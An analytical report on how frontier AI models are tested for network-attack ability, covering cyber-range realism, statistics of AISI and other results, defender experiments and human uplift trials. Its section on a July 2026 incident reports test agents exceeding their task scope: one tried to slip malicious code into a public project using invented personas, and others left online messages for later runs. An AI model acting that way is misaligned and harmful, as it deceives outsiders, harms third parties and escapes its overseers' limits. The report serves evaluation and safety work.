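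Limits on time and steps also complicate comparisons. AgentCyberRange stops each task after two hours, or after 500 steps on the internal networks. A low score may therefore reflect these limits as well as the clutter and the defenders.

### Checking the realism of a range

The table gives only the direction of each effect. To find out how large the effects are, evaluators have to calibrate the range by comparing it with something whose difficulty they know.

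The simplest check is to have security experts who did not build the range try to complete it. If one succeeds, it can be completed. Their times also show how hard the range is for people. Public security contests already provide such times, as Ghanem notes, but for the tasks that AISI commissions itself, it has to get people to attempt them.

Estimates of how long experts take must also include those who give up. Suppose three of five experts finish in 10, 14 and 18 hours and the other two give up after 40 hours. The average for those who finished is 14 hours, but the median for all five is 18, and even the median doesn't show how long the other two would have needed.

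The same experts have to work on a range and on real company networks to establish how alike the two are, because solve times from the range alone describe only the range. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks with permission, could attempt the range and compare it with their recent jobs at companies of similar size. If they need 20 hours on the range and usually need 60 at a client, people finish the range about three times as fast as a real job. The ratio for a model might differ. Ghanem describes much of the searching in a realistic attack as boring, and says AISI cares a lot about measuring how people and models compare on such work.

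An evaluator can also run a blind comparison, giving investigators anonymised descriptions of ten simulated and ten real networks and asking which are which and why. An investigator who guesses will get about ten right and has only a 2% chance of getting 15 or more. The reasons matter as much as the total. If investigators recognise the ranges by their tidy machine names, the builders can easily change the names, which may also make the test harder for a model to recognise. If they recognise them because every account has exactly the access it needs, the builders have found a functional difference that probably affects the model's score. Even if investigators do no better than chance, this shows only that the networks look alike on paper, so the comparison can supplement expert trials but not replace them.

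An evaluator can compare logs from the range with logs from real intrusions or penetration tests, looking at the time spent on each stage, the number of dead ends and the alerts raised. If penetration testers spend half their time at real companies finding out what is on the network, but the same testers spend only a tenth of their time doing so on the range, the range demands too little searching. Using the same people in both settings matters because models and people may divide their time differently even on identical networks.

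**Changing one feature at a time.** The most direct way to measure the effect of a simplification is to run the same model on two versions of a range that differ only in that respect. Liu and colleagues came close to this by varying how much information the model received. At the lowest level of help, a model attacking an internal network received only the address of the entry point. The next level added a map of the network, and the highest added specific weaknesses. For web applications, they first added which pages had flaws, then the type of flaw on each page.

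The best system, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, succeeded on 31.7% of the internal tasks with the least help and 46.3% with the most. On the web applications, its success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0%. A map alone made little difference for several systems, but knowing which web pages had flaws raised success rates by up to 21.8 percentage points. For these models, revealing where the flaws are therefore inflates the score much more than revealing the network's layout. AgentCyberRange provides less evidence about how its other features affect scores, because its eight networks differ in many ways at once.

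Such experiments need more runs than most evaluators make. Suppose a model takes over a tidy range in 12 of 20 attempts and a cluttered copy in 7 of 20. The estimated effect is 25 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 55, so clutter might make no difference. Changing one feature at a time also misses interactions between features. For example, a penalty for being detected has no effect on a range without monitoring, and monitoring may matter much more once there is a penalty. Testing every combination of eight features with two settings each would take 256 versions of the range, compared with nine for a baseline and eight single changes, so evaluators have to pick the combinations of features that seem most likely to interact.

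Builders can use the results to decide what to spend money on. If adding clutter changes the score by three points with a narrow interval, they can leave it out and report the three-point effect. A developer could then include that effect in the description of differences that the EU code suggests.

### When the realism reached real people

AISI gave the models it tested internet access because real attackers have it. In July 2026 the institute was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

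In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained it within about an hour. The investigation found no harm to anyone, though AISI said that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

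The agents had not escaped from their closed environment, because AISI had deliberately opened the connection to let them download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. OpenAI said that such incidents involved conditions and reduced safeguards that did not reflect ordinary use of its models. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional scenario. The incident is therefore good evidence of what the models could attempt under those settings, but weak evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere.

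Faults in the range contributed to this behavior. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outside people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. Neither fault fully explains the behavior, since some agents did the same even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

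The open connection also made the test a less reliable measurement. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Those runs were not independent, so a success rate calculated from them would look more precise than it was.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had made all three and could resume most of its testing:

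- It tightened control of internet access, which testers now have to justify for each evaluation.
- It introduced monitoring that follows a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope. In July, general security monitoring had caught the activity only after the fact.
- It reassessed how it designs tests, on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. The institute had also said that it would check that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

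Restricting internet access need not reduce a cyber range's functional fidelity much. If a model needs the connection only to fetch tools, a local library of those tools serves the same purpose. Some attacks involve deceiving outsiders, but evaluators can simulate the outsiders too. In September 2026, AISI used simulations to test GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned attacks on outside software projects, and found more such activity than in earlier OpenAI models.

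The new restrictions may change scores, since a model without the internet loses access to both published solutions and information that a real attacker would have. To compare results from before and after the change, AISI would need to run at least one older model on the same range with and without the restrictions, using a recorded copy of the open internet so that nobody outside the institute is at risk.

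## What success on the UK institute's ranges supports

In April 2026 AISI reported that a model had completed a range simulating a small, weakly defended company. By December two models had taken over a much better-protected range in every run they completed. AISI has published enough about these ranges for outsiders to work out which claims about real companies the results support.

### The Last Ones

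In The Last Ones, the weakly defended range, an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. At the time, AISI built each range as a chain of flaws for an attacker who already had access to the network, so a route to the end always existed. Nobody defended the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

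Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or about 220 in total. The three attempts that finished account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly better than Opus. Most of Mythos's lead therefore came from the three that finished. If the other seven all stopped at the same step, a better harness might get the model past it and raise the success rate a lot. If they stopped at different steps, the model is probably unreliable over a long attack, which is harder to fix. Mythos was also still making progress at the token limit, so its success rate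 would probably have been higher with a larger budget.

AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. This is a careful reading of the evidence, though the plural "systems" goes slightly beyond a test of one network. The extrapolation is reasonable if the range's flaws are common in small companies. People who investigate intrusions could check whether they are.

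### Cooling Tower

The Cooling Tower range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, but it also contains ordinary IT systems, and the April version of Mythos got stuck in those. The result therefore provides very little evidence about how well the model could attack industrial systems. AISI made this point, but a reader who saw only "failed the industrial range" could easily have been reassured about the safety of power stations. Testers could start some attempts inside the industrial part to measure it separately.

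AISI then received a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A claim has to specify the version, because "Claude Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" would have become false even though the model's name stayed the same.

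The improvement on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress. If the two versions were equally good, their results would still differ by at least three successes, in either direction, about 37% of the time by chance. The completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence, because no model had completed it before.

### What the time horizons add

Two ranges are too few to show a trend, so AISI measures progress by models' time horizons on its self-contained tasks, again in experts' working time and at 80% reliability. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what recent models can do but lets it compare them with older ones. It estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

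In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which means growth of about sixfold a year instead of threefold. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR's data on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

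The method works less well for the strongest models. Experts have timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on estimates for the others. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos completes all six every time, so AISI can no longer use the suite to find the model's limit.

A time horizon is also a poor guide to how a model will do on a range. Under the 2.5 million token limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks in the suite. On The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens, it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. The range takes longer than any of those tasks and requires the model to link steps across several machines, so these results can't show which difference made it harder. AISI limits its claim to tasks similar to those in the suite.

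The time horizons are more useful for judging how long a claim will stay true. If a particular version of a model can take over a particular range, that remains true for as long as both exist, but the claim that no available model can do it may be true for only a few months.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with separately managed sections for corporate, management and research systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Zorz lists endpoint protection, a workstation reserved for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic among its defences. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether models can discover and exploit a route through such a network by themselves when nobody has planted one. The models received only the goal.

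Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra made a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. Counting that run as a failure would only lower the bottom of the 95% interval for the model's success rate from 72% to 62%.

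The "five hours" in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Its median run took almost three times as long. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months spent building the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares passing a test with making one. The useful comparison would be with human experts attacking the same range. AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

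Even without a human comparison, the cost helps show who could afford an attack like this one. The "technical non-expert" in the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues has $1,000 to spend, enough for five runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Money would therefore not stop such a person from attempting the attack, but having to obtain the model without its safeguards or set up the harness might.

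GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Even ten failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate as high as 31%. The difference between the generations is probably real, since Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found GPT-6 Astra well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any of Irregular's hardest challenges.

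How the two Astra models succeeded may matter more than how often they did. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. A model that can work out a new attack depends less on the weaknesses a range's builders left in place than a model that only repeats known attacks. That ability is a better reason to expect success on other networks than another dozen runs on Zero Energy would be.

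### How Zero Energy differs from a real company

AISI's report lists many differences between the test and an attack on a real company. Some make the result overstate the danger, some make it understate the danger, and several could do either.

| Difference | Effect on the estimate of danger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No security operations centre | Overstates | Staff might have stopped an attack that took most of a day |
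| Some Windows protections off | Overstates | Companies that use them would be harder to attack |
| Software updates from before September 2026 | Overstates for companies that update promptly | The range lacked at least ten weeks of repairs when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Router fault | Overstates for an attack from outside | The models reached internal services without breaking in first |
| Safeguards disabled | Overstates for the public product | Ordinary customers get a model that refuses more |
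| Narrow goal | Overstates for harm | An attacker would still have to steal or damage something |
| No cloud services | Unclear | There were fewer ways in, but also no cloud security tools |
| No users | Unclear | The model could not deceive staff, and staff could not report anything odd |
| Small network, no old machines | Unclear | There was less to search, but also less neglected equipment |
| No human helper | Understates | A skilled person could have steered the model when it got stuck |
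| Limited harness and budget, no internet | Understates | Attackers may have better tools and more to spend |

Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so an evaluator can't add them up to get a corrected success rate. Which ones matter depends on the claim. Someone who argues that the model is dangerous to real companies has to address the differences that overstate the danger, but can ignore the missing human helper, which understates it. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it failed, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, has to address the missing human helper, since the model might have succeeded with one. The missing security team supports the developer's argument, because the model failed even without defenders.

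According to Thesis9, AISI says the results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' abilities, since a better harness or a larger budget could only reveal more of them. It would be wrong about their success rate against companies, because they could succeed less often than twelve times out of twelve on networks with a security team, all protections switched on and a router that works properly.

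The missing security team may be the most important difference. A median run of 15.4 hours would give staff most of a day to notice the intrusion, and GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours would give them nearly two days. But they would notice only if the model did something that caught their attention, and the test was not designed to measure whether a model can avoid detection.

Thesis9 reports that, because of the router fault, AISI regards the models as having started, in effect, from an assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result therefore can't support a claim about breaking in from the internet, though it can still support one about what happens after someone has got in, for instance through a deceived employee. AISI plans to separate the two in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

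The lack of cloud services also limits the claim. AISI notes that most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and that a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. Zero Energy provides no direct evidence about attacks on those services. An evaluator could restrict the claim to companies that run everything themselves, but it would then cover few companies.

### Twelve runs, one network

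The exact 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 74% to 100% for 12 in 12. Both intervals assume that the runs are independent. That assumption failed in July 2026, when AISI's agents left messages online that later agents used. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a similar case, in which one model saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had already made. AISI kept the internet off during the Zero Energy runs, which prevented agents from leaving messages online for later runs. Testers also have to restore the range to its original state before every run.

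Even if the runs are independent, the intervals cover only further runs on the same network. Suppose that half of all hardened networks have an opening that GPT-6.2 Astra would find every time, and that the other half have none. If AISI picked one network at random, the chance of seeing twelve takeovers in twelve runs would be one in two. Someone who mistook the twelve runs for twelve networks would calculate one in 4,096 and wrongly conclude that nearly all hardened networks are open to attack.

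To make a claim about a class of networks, an evaluator has to sample networks. If exactly 80% of the class would fall, the chance that n randomly chosen networks all fall is 0.8ⁿ. This is 5.5% for 13 networks and 4.4% for 14. An evaluator who tests 14 and sees all of them fall can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 80% of the class would. Other claims need different numbers:

| Share of the class that would fall | Networks needed if all fall | Networks needed if one holds out |
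|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 8 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |

The evaluator has to decide in advance when a network counts as having fallen, such as after one takeover in up to three attempts. By the same calculation, if a single randomly chosen network falls, that supports only the claim that at least 5% of the class would fall. Success on Zero Energy doesn't strictly support even that claim, because AISI designed the network and did not draw it from any population.

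At five months each, building 14 such ranges one after another would take almost six years. They would also be a sample of what AISI and its partners think a hardened network looks like, rather than of companies' real networks. A random sample would need a list of real companies that fit the definition, and their permission to test or copy their networks. The companies that agreed might well have better security than those that refused, which would make the estimate too low for the whole class.

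An easier approach is to look at how the twelve runs succeeded. If they all used the same opening, closing it might have prevented all twelve successes, and the result would mostly reflect one mistake in one network. If they used several unrelated openings, or if the model found a new one after the testers closed the first, success on other networks would be much more plausible. Evaluators could test this by repairing each opening the model uses and running the model again. They would learn how many repairs it takes to keep the model out, which a company's security staff would probably find more useful than a success rate.

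More runs of the Astra models on the current range would add little, because both already succeed on every attempt and differ only in time and cost. AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon stop separating the strongest models, and RAND agrees that tests need active defenders. Zero Energy had automatic defences, but it did not separate these two models even the first time AISI used it.

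### The strongest claim each range supports

For The Last Ones, the later version of Mythos Preview gives the stronger result. As with the invented six takeovers of range R, six successes in ten attempts support a success rate of at least a quarter, so the claim can be:

> This version can take over one small, weakly defended network with a planted attack route, without human help, if it starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. It would succeed in at least a quarter of further attempts.

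Cooling Tower supports a lower figure but adds the industrial systems:

> Under the same conditions, this version can complete an attack in at least 7% of further attempts on one undefended simulated network that includes industrial systems.

For Zero Energy, the claim has to include the models' head start and the disabled safeguards:

> With its safeguards off and the equivalent of a foothold, GPT-6.2 Astra can find an attack route that nobody planted and gain administrative control of the research systems on one small, hardened network with automatic protection and no security team. It would succeed in at least 74% of further attempts on that network.

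The Zero Energy result also comes close to refuting the general claim that a well-configured network can keep such a model from spreading even when nobody is watching. One counterexample would refute the claim, but this network had a faulty router, some protections switched off and ten weeks of missing updates, so a defender could object that it was not well configured. AISI could answer this objection by fixing all three problems and running the test again.

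## Testing against defenders and on real systems

Even with those three problems fixed, Zero Energy would still have no defenders monitoring it. The most direct way to measure a defender's effect is to attack the same network twice, once with a defender and once without. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, using AI models as both attackers and defenders.

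### The same networks with and without a defender

Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every comparison. The defender was either a second copy of Opus or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on a company's own hardware. The attacker had an hour to recover hidden strings on two simulated networks, of 6 and 30 machines. The researchers also used two commercial ranges, one modelled on a company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency. On these ranges, they counted the machines the attacker took over.

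The tests on the simulated networks compared three arrangements: a defender on one machine along a likely attack route, a separate defender on every machine, and a central defender controlling all of them. On the commercial ranges, the defender had administrative access throughout.

| Network | Defence | Attacker's result without it | Attacker's result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | One machine guarded | 6 of 6 strings | 4 of 6 strings |
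| 6 machines | Every machine guarded, or a central defender | 6 of 6 strings | None |
| 30 machines | One machine guarded | 20 of 30 strings | 18 to 21 of 30 strings |
| 30 machines | Every machine guarded, or a central defender | 20 of 30 strings | None |
| Company range | Opus | 11 machines | 6 machines |
| Company range | alias2-mini | 11 machines | 11 machines |
| Two-organisation range | Opus or alias2-mini | 16 machines | None |

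The paper's summary gives the attacker's success rate against defenders as 0–55%. The 55% appears to be the 6 machines out of 11. The range leaves out the defences that did little, so it isn't the success rate for defended networks in general. Guarding one machine out of 30 made no clear difference, because the attacker could get in through others like it. In the company network test, the defender, alias2-mini, locked itself out after four hours, and the attacker did as well as it had with no defender.

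The scores of zero on the 30-machine network also need careful interpretation, because the successful defenders stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable. This would also have stopped a company from doing business, but the score counts only what the attacker captured. A fairer test would include simulated users and penalise a defender that cut them off.

With no defender present on the two-organisation range, the attacker took 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions, but only 3 in the first session, which lasted just over four hours. The runs against defenders ended after about seven hours and five hours, once the attacker had stopped making progress, so the shorter time may explain part of the fall from 16 machines to zero. One defender, alias2-mini, put its blocking rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network, yet the attacker still got nothing.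 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this mainly to protections the network already had, such as strong passwords. Opus did detect and block the attacker, but alias2-mini achieved the same score despite its mistakes, so we can't tell from the score how much Opus contributed.

The company range provides better evidence. With Opus defending, the attacker still gained control of the network's accounts, but it needed 12 hours 9 minutes instead of 4 hours 11 minutes. It also took 6 machines instead of 11, but this is weaker evidence because the 11 came from the better of two undefended sessions. In the other, some workstations crashed and the attacker took only 6.

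The set-up also favoured the defenders. They had full documentation of the network and, on the commercial ranges, a 30-minute head start. Companies know their own networks but rarely get half an hour's warning of an attack. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so the researchers think they probably overestimated how well defenders detect attacks. They also made very few runs of each arrangement, so chance could easily account for the smaller differences.

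Adding a defender can make a test invalid in new ways. In one run, the attacker read the defender's instructions, including passwords, because both agents were running on the same machine. An evaluator who hadn't read the logs might have recorded the run as a successful attack on a defended network. The researchers moved the agents to separate machines.

Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company behind alias2-mini, or for CYBER RANGES, which sells the commercial exercises. Both firms would benefit if customers decided that undefended ranges were obsolete and that small models made good defenders, though the researchers do, to their credit, describe alias2-mini's failure in detail. The general finding, that a defender with access to every machine can make an attack much harder, is plausible and cheap to check, since the central defender cost $1.31 on the 30-machine network.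 But the size of the effect varied from nothing to total prevention, so an evaluator can't account for defenders by applying a standard discount to a success rate from an undefended range.

### One attacker, two security teams

Human defenders vary just as much. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on a government services organisation and a water utility that had asked the agency's red team to attack them. The human attackers targeted both at the same time with nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary from the water industry's security information service.

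At the government organisation, the red team got in, spread, and reached sensitive business systems and cloud accounts without any effective response. The security tools had raised alerts, but *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that these were of low and medium severity and that staff were also receiving thousands of false alarms, some rated higher. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) adds that the organisation had several security teams, which used different tools and could not see each other's alerts. The red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion, and nobody had.

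At the water utility, three employees fell for deceptive messages, and the security staff isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The red team then had insiders provide the access it would have gained if nobody had noticed. With that access, it took over the network and reached cloud accounts. The security staff then detected the red team on a machine at the edge of the utility's industrial network and isolated that machine too.

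According to Starks's headline, the water sector passed, while according to Paganini's, both organisations were compromised. Both are right, because the utility stopped an attack from outside at its first stage but lost control of its network to an attacker who started inside. If a model begins a range with a foothold, an evaluator should compare its result only with the part of the utility's exercise in which the attacker started inside.

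Two volunteer organisations can't show how common either kind of security team is. They also differed in more than their staff, so the exercise does not establish why one did better. WaterISAC credits the utility's knowledge of what normal activity looks like and its defenders' authority to act quickly, and says that a bigger budget was not the reason. Both organisations had a security operations centre, so the comparison does show that organisations with one can differ in how well they defend themselves.

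A simple calculation shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose a security team is equally likely to notice an intrusion in any hour and takes m hours on average. The chance that an attack lasting t hours stays unnoticed is then e^(−t/m). An attack of 15 hours, about GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, has a 54% chance of staying unnoticed by a team that takes 24 hours on average, and about one chance in 1,800 against a team that takes two. Shortening the attack to 5 hours raises those chances to 81% and 8%, so a faster model gains proportionally far more against the quick team. In practice, some stages of an attack are easier to notice than others, so an evaluator would need detection times for each stage.

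A claim that uses the word "defended" should include those times and whether staff were on duty, could disconnect a machine without asking permission, and knew that a test was coming. Defenders who expect an attack may look at alerts that they would ignore in an ordinary week. An earlier advisory, CISA (2024), describes a stricter exercise in which the red team imitates a state's hackers over a long period without warning the defenders. The team measures how long an intruder could remain on the network, and works with the staff to improve their detection only afterwards.

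### AI agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) includes the human comparison that Zero Energy lacks. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. AI agents searched the same networks, some in existing harnesses and others in ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers built for long tasks. The researchers compared the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work with the professionals' results, and scored each flaw on its severity and on the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it.

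The best of the ten professionals scored 111.4. A version of ARTEMIS that combined several models came second with 95.2, and 9 of its 11 findings were valid. A version running GPT-5 alone scored 53.2 and cost about $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional. Only 55% of that version's findings were valid, whereas eight of the professionals submitted no invalid findings.

The study also suggests that capture-the-flag tasks can hide differences between harnesses that matter on real networks. On a public collection of these tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in a simpler harness, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in the simpler harness. A developer who had compared the harnesses only on the short tasks would have concluded that an attacker's choice between them hardly mattered. The network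 comparison rests on one run of each harness, but the gap is plausible because the simpler harness lost track of the overall goal on a large network.

Real systems also exposed abilities that a text-only range might miss. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS overlooked because reaching it required a graphical interface. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers could not open it. The researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty was noticing flaws, which a range with a planted route makes easier.

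The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. All participants started with a student account and had only ten hours for work that usually takes one or two weeks. The score measures flaws found and exploited, so it does not show whether any agent could have completed a damaging attack. The study resolves much of the uncertainty about how agents perform on a real network rather than a simulated one, but it adds no evidence about how they would perform against defenders trying to stop them. Its models date from 2025, so its ranking of people and AI agents is also out of date.

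### Real software under fixed conditions

A live network changes from day to day, and once its owners fix the flaws that one model found, the next model faces a different test. Irregular designed *FrontierCyber* to make tests on real systems repeatable. Each challenge tests a model against a phone, router, database or online service that runs real software with its normal protections. Irregular's testers plant no flaws in the main challenges and do not tell the model where to look.

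Testers fix the environment, objective and configuration before the run. The environment is the system and its settings. The objective is a security outcome, such as reading a protected file, and is the same for every model. The configuration sets the model's starting access, tools, information and budget. A hidden value that the model can obtain only by achieving the objective proves success, whatever route the model took.

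This design requires much less extrapolation because the test uses the real product. If a model breaks the current version of a widely used program in its usual configuration, the flaw exists wherever people run that version in the same way. Irregular says it is reporting its findings to the vendors after one model combined several new flaws to reach private information on a phone. Such a result still applies only to the program or device tested. A company may use the program behind other protections, and an attacker may need to break much more than one program to reach anything valuable.

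Without a planted flaw, nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is. Irregular estimates the difficulty from features such as the amount of earlier security scrutiny and the strength of the protections, and sorts the challenges into four bands. After the run, it revises the estimate using expert review and automated checks of what the model did. Partial progress also counts. For example, testers install an app with a distinctive name on a phone. If that name appears in the reasoning of a model that should have access only to the browser, the model has probably got past a boundary, even if it never reached the objective.

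Judging the difficulty of challenges partly by the models' own performance risks circularity. A challenge that every model fails may be very hard or impossible. Irregular therefore interprets results across the whole collection rather than from any single challenge. It also compares models only on the same dated version of the collection and at the same time, because a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September.

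Irregular has published few numbers, so outsiders can judge the design but not yet the results. In the current challenges, no one responds to the attack, though Irregular mentions that it could extend them by requiring the attacker to avoid alerts.

AISI has tested models on a real system with real monitoring. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, which is separate from the version its researchers use and contains no real data. The attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. This fills one gap in Zero Energy, which had no cloud services. The platform's flaws were also mistakes by AISI's own engineers, not parts of a designed puzzle.

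AISI used three methods. A model read the source code and listed possible flaws, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher worked with a model and approved each of its actions. Reading the code produced the most reports of "high" and "critical" problems, but an experienced engineer found that many were impossible to exploit or less serious than the model had rated them, so a count of such reports would have been a poor measure of attack ability. The other two methods both found a real five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens.

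The staging copy had the same detection systems as the working platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one flagged some aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected traffic. An evaluator who wrote only that the target "had monitoring" would obscure this difference. AISI does not report how long the advanced system took to raise an alert, or whether it did so before the agent reached the data. Both are needed to judge whether staff could have stopped the agent.

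The UK government has also tried models on the code behind its public services. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which staff from nine organisations used models to search for weaknesses in code the government had already published. In a month they recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. Some findings were critical and previously unknown, while others were already known or covered by another protection. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

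This is good evidence that models can find flaws that nobody planted, in software that people depend on. It is much weaker evidence about intrusion, because the models searched code and did not have to get through a defended network. The figure of 407 is not a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the code contained. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that several models did about equally well when people gave them narrow tasks within a well-designed process, and that the best findings still relied heavily on human expertise. The models and experts produced the result together, and neither this trial nor AISI's had a comparison group of experts doing the same search without a model.

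### Why uplift needs human users

Uplift is the difference between an attacker's success rate with the model and without it, so a test of the model alone can't measure it. Suppose a model takes over a cyber range in 60% of attempts by itself. Novices who succeed 1% of the time unaided might reach only 5% with the model, because most of them never get it running properly. Experts might go from 60% to 65%. The uplift would be 4 points for novices and 5 for experts, and neither figure could be worked out from the model's own score.

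Biology offers a good model for measuring this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Several features of the trial would transfer directly to a cyber trial:

- The researchers assigned people at random to the internet alone or to the internet plus leading AI models. The comparison therefore measured what the models added to a search engine.
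- Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before the assignment, so the model group did not have to learn the tools from nothing.
- The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people judging success did not know who had used a model.
- People who dropped out counted as failures. Leaving them out would have flattered whichever group lost more of its weaker members.
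- The models ran without their safety filters, as in AISI's capability tests.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial found no clear uplift, but it could not rule out that the models more than doubled the chance of success, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had.

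The intermediate steps were more informative. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. A cyber trial in which few people complete the whole attack should likewise record how far each person got, and it should include at least one task that a fair number of people can finish unaided.

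### What the cyber trials found

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial conducted at RAND for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people at different skill levels attempted three simulated attacks, with half randomly assigned to use AI models. Most differences in completion between the two groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, completion was 18 percentage points higher with the models among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical experience. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks.

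When both groups score close to zero, a trial can show that the models did not make the task easy, but it can't distinguish a useless model from one that helped people complete most of the steps. Results on the early steps are again more informative. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with getting started, through basic skills, motivation or both. If that is right, the models might mainly increase the number of people who attempt attacks. A completion rate among people who have already agreed to take part would not measure this.

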